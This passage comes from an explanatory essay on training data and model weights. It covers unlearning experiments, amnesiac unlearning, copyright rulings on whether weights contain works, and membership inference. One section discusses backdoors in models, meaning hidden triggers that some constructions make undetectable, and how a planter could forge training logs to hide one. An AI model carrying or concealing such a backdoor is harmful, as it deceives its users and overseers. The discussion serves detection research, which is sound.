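With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value, and 6 per cent of a random value is added to it. A larger α makes the resulting model more resistant, but the model then takes longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

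The advantage was smaller on a more realistic test. When Lee and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights, their method made the knowledge slower to return but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

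### Knowledge without an address

These experiments answer part of the sceptical case by showing that two models can behave in nearly the same way and still respond very differently to further training. That difference matters to anyone who releases a model that others can modify, and it can't be seen in the models' current outputs.

But the difference is in the finished weights, not in their histories. A copy of the first student's weights would relearn Korean just as quickly. The sceptic can therefore accept these results by counting a model's response to further training as part of what it can do.

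The experiments also don't show that it matters where each example left its trace. Deeb and Roger found that models still contained dates, but did not identify which passages had supplied them or which weights held them. The first student's knowledge of Korean could be anywhere in its weights. Lee and colleagues removed it without having to locate it, by shrinking every weight or by starting again with new ones.

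Reordering the neurons separates these questions. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights moves every trace in them to a new position in the file without changing what the model encodes. Their gradients swap too, so training restores suppressed knowledge at the same rate as before. Rescaling also leaves the present outputs unchanged, but it can change how far they move in the next training step, as the two versions of the one-neuron network showed. The size of a weight can therefore affect what a model will learn.

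One unlearning method, amnesiac machine learning, does use each example's trace directly. Thudi and colleagues describe it as recording the change that each example makes to the weights during training, then subtracting those changes when somebody asks for the example to be forgotten. This makes an example's running account useful, but subtracting even an exact record may not produce the model that training without the example would have produced. In the earlier model with two copies of one example, each copy contributed 2.5 to a final weight of 5. Subtracting one copy's contribution leaves 2.5, while training without that copy gives 5.

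Knowing where knowledge is stored in the weights can still be useful as a means to an end. Selective gradient masking, for example, lets a developer remove unwanted knowledge by deleting weights chosen in advance, which avoids the long repair that Lee and colleagues needed. The location is useful because it makes this removal possible, and other suitable weights would have worked just as well.

### Looking for defects in the training history

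A record of training might also reveal defects that nobody can find in the finished model. One such defect is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights, at least for some simple kinds of network. If such a backdoor formed during training, a log of the weight changes might show it developing.

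Weight-level attribution has an advantage here because ordinary prediction-level attribution needs a query, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no misbehaviour to trace back to the data. The developer could still search a log of weight changes for unusual updates. It is unclear whether this search would find a backdoor. The log of the small language model described earlier helped to find neurons linked to common words, but the method couldn't distinguish widely spread changes from noise, so it might miss a backdoor built from many small changes.

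Even if it worked, the training history would be evidence of the defect, not part of it. Suppose one company has a model and its complete training log, and another has only a copy of the weights. Both models contain the backdoor and respond to the trigger in the same way, but the first company has a better chance of finding the backdoor. The evidence is only as reliable as the log, and someone who planted a backdoor deliberately would have a reason to forge the relevant steps.

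### Whether weights contain a work

In a copyright case, a court may have to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of somebody's work. Two rulings from November 2025 differed on this.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty later received permission to appeal on this point.

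A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court considered the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. The court ruled that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them, even though the weights were only numbers used to calculate probabilities. That judgment was also open to appeal.

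The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the facts were different. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, only that making the weights had involved copying. The London court therefore held that this copying did not make the weights themselves a copy. The Munich court had evidence that the model could still produce the works. Neither court had to decide which weights held a photograph or a song, and reordering a model's neurons would not strengthen a defendant's argument.

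Other claims do depend on history, such as the claim that a developer trained a model on a particular work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why this is hard to prove from a finished model. A membership inference attack uses a model's responses to estimate whether the model was trained on a particular item. To make a positive result convincing, the owner of a work would need to know how often the attack gives a positive result for models that were not trained on the work. This rate is hard to measure for a large model, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what the training data contained, and retraining without the work takes too much computation.

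Zhang and colleagues consider it sounder to extract the work from the model, as GEMA did with the lyrics, or to plant specially designed or watermarked data before training. In a talk on the test for unforgeable training steps, Teodora Baluta proposed that courts could use the test to settle such disputes. The test needs checkpoints from the training run, so the owner of a work could use it only if the developer had kept and shared them.
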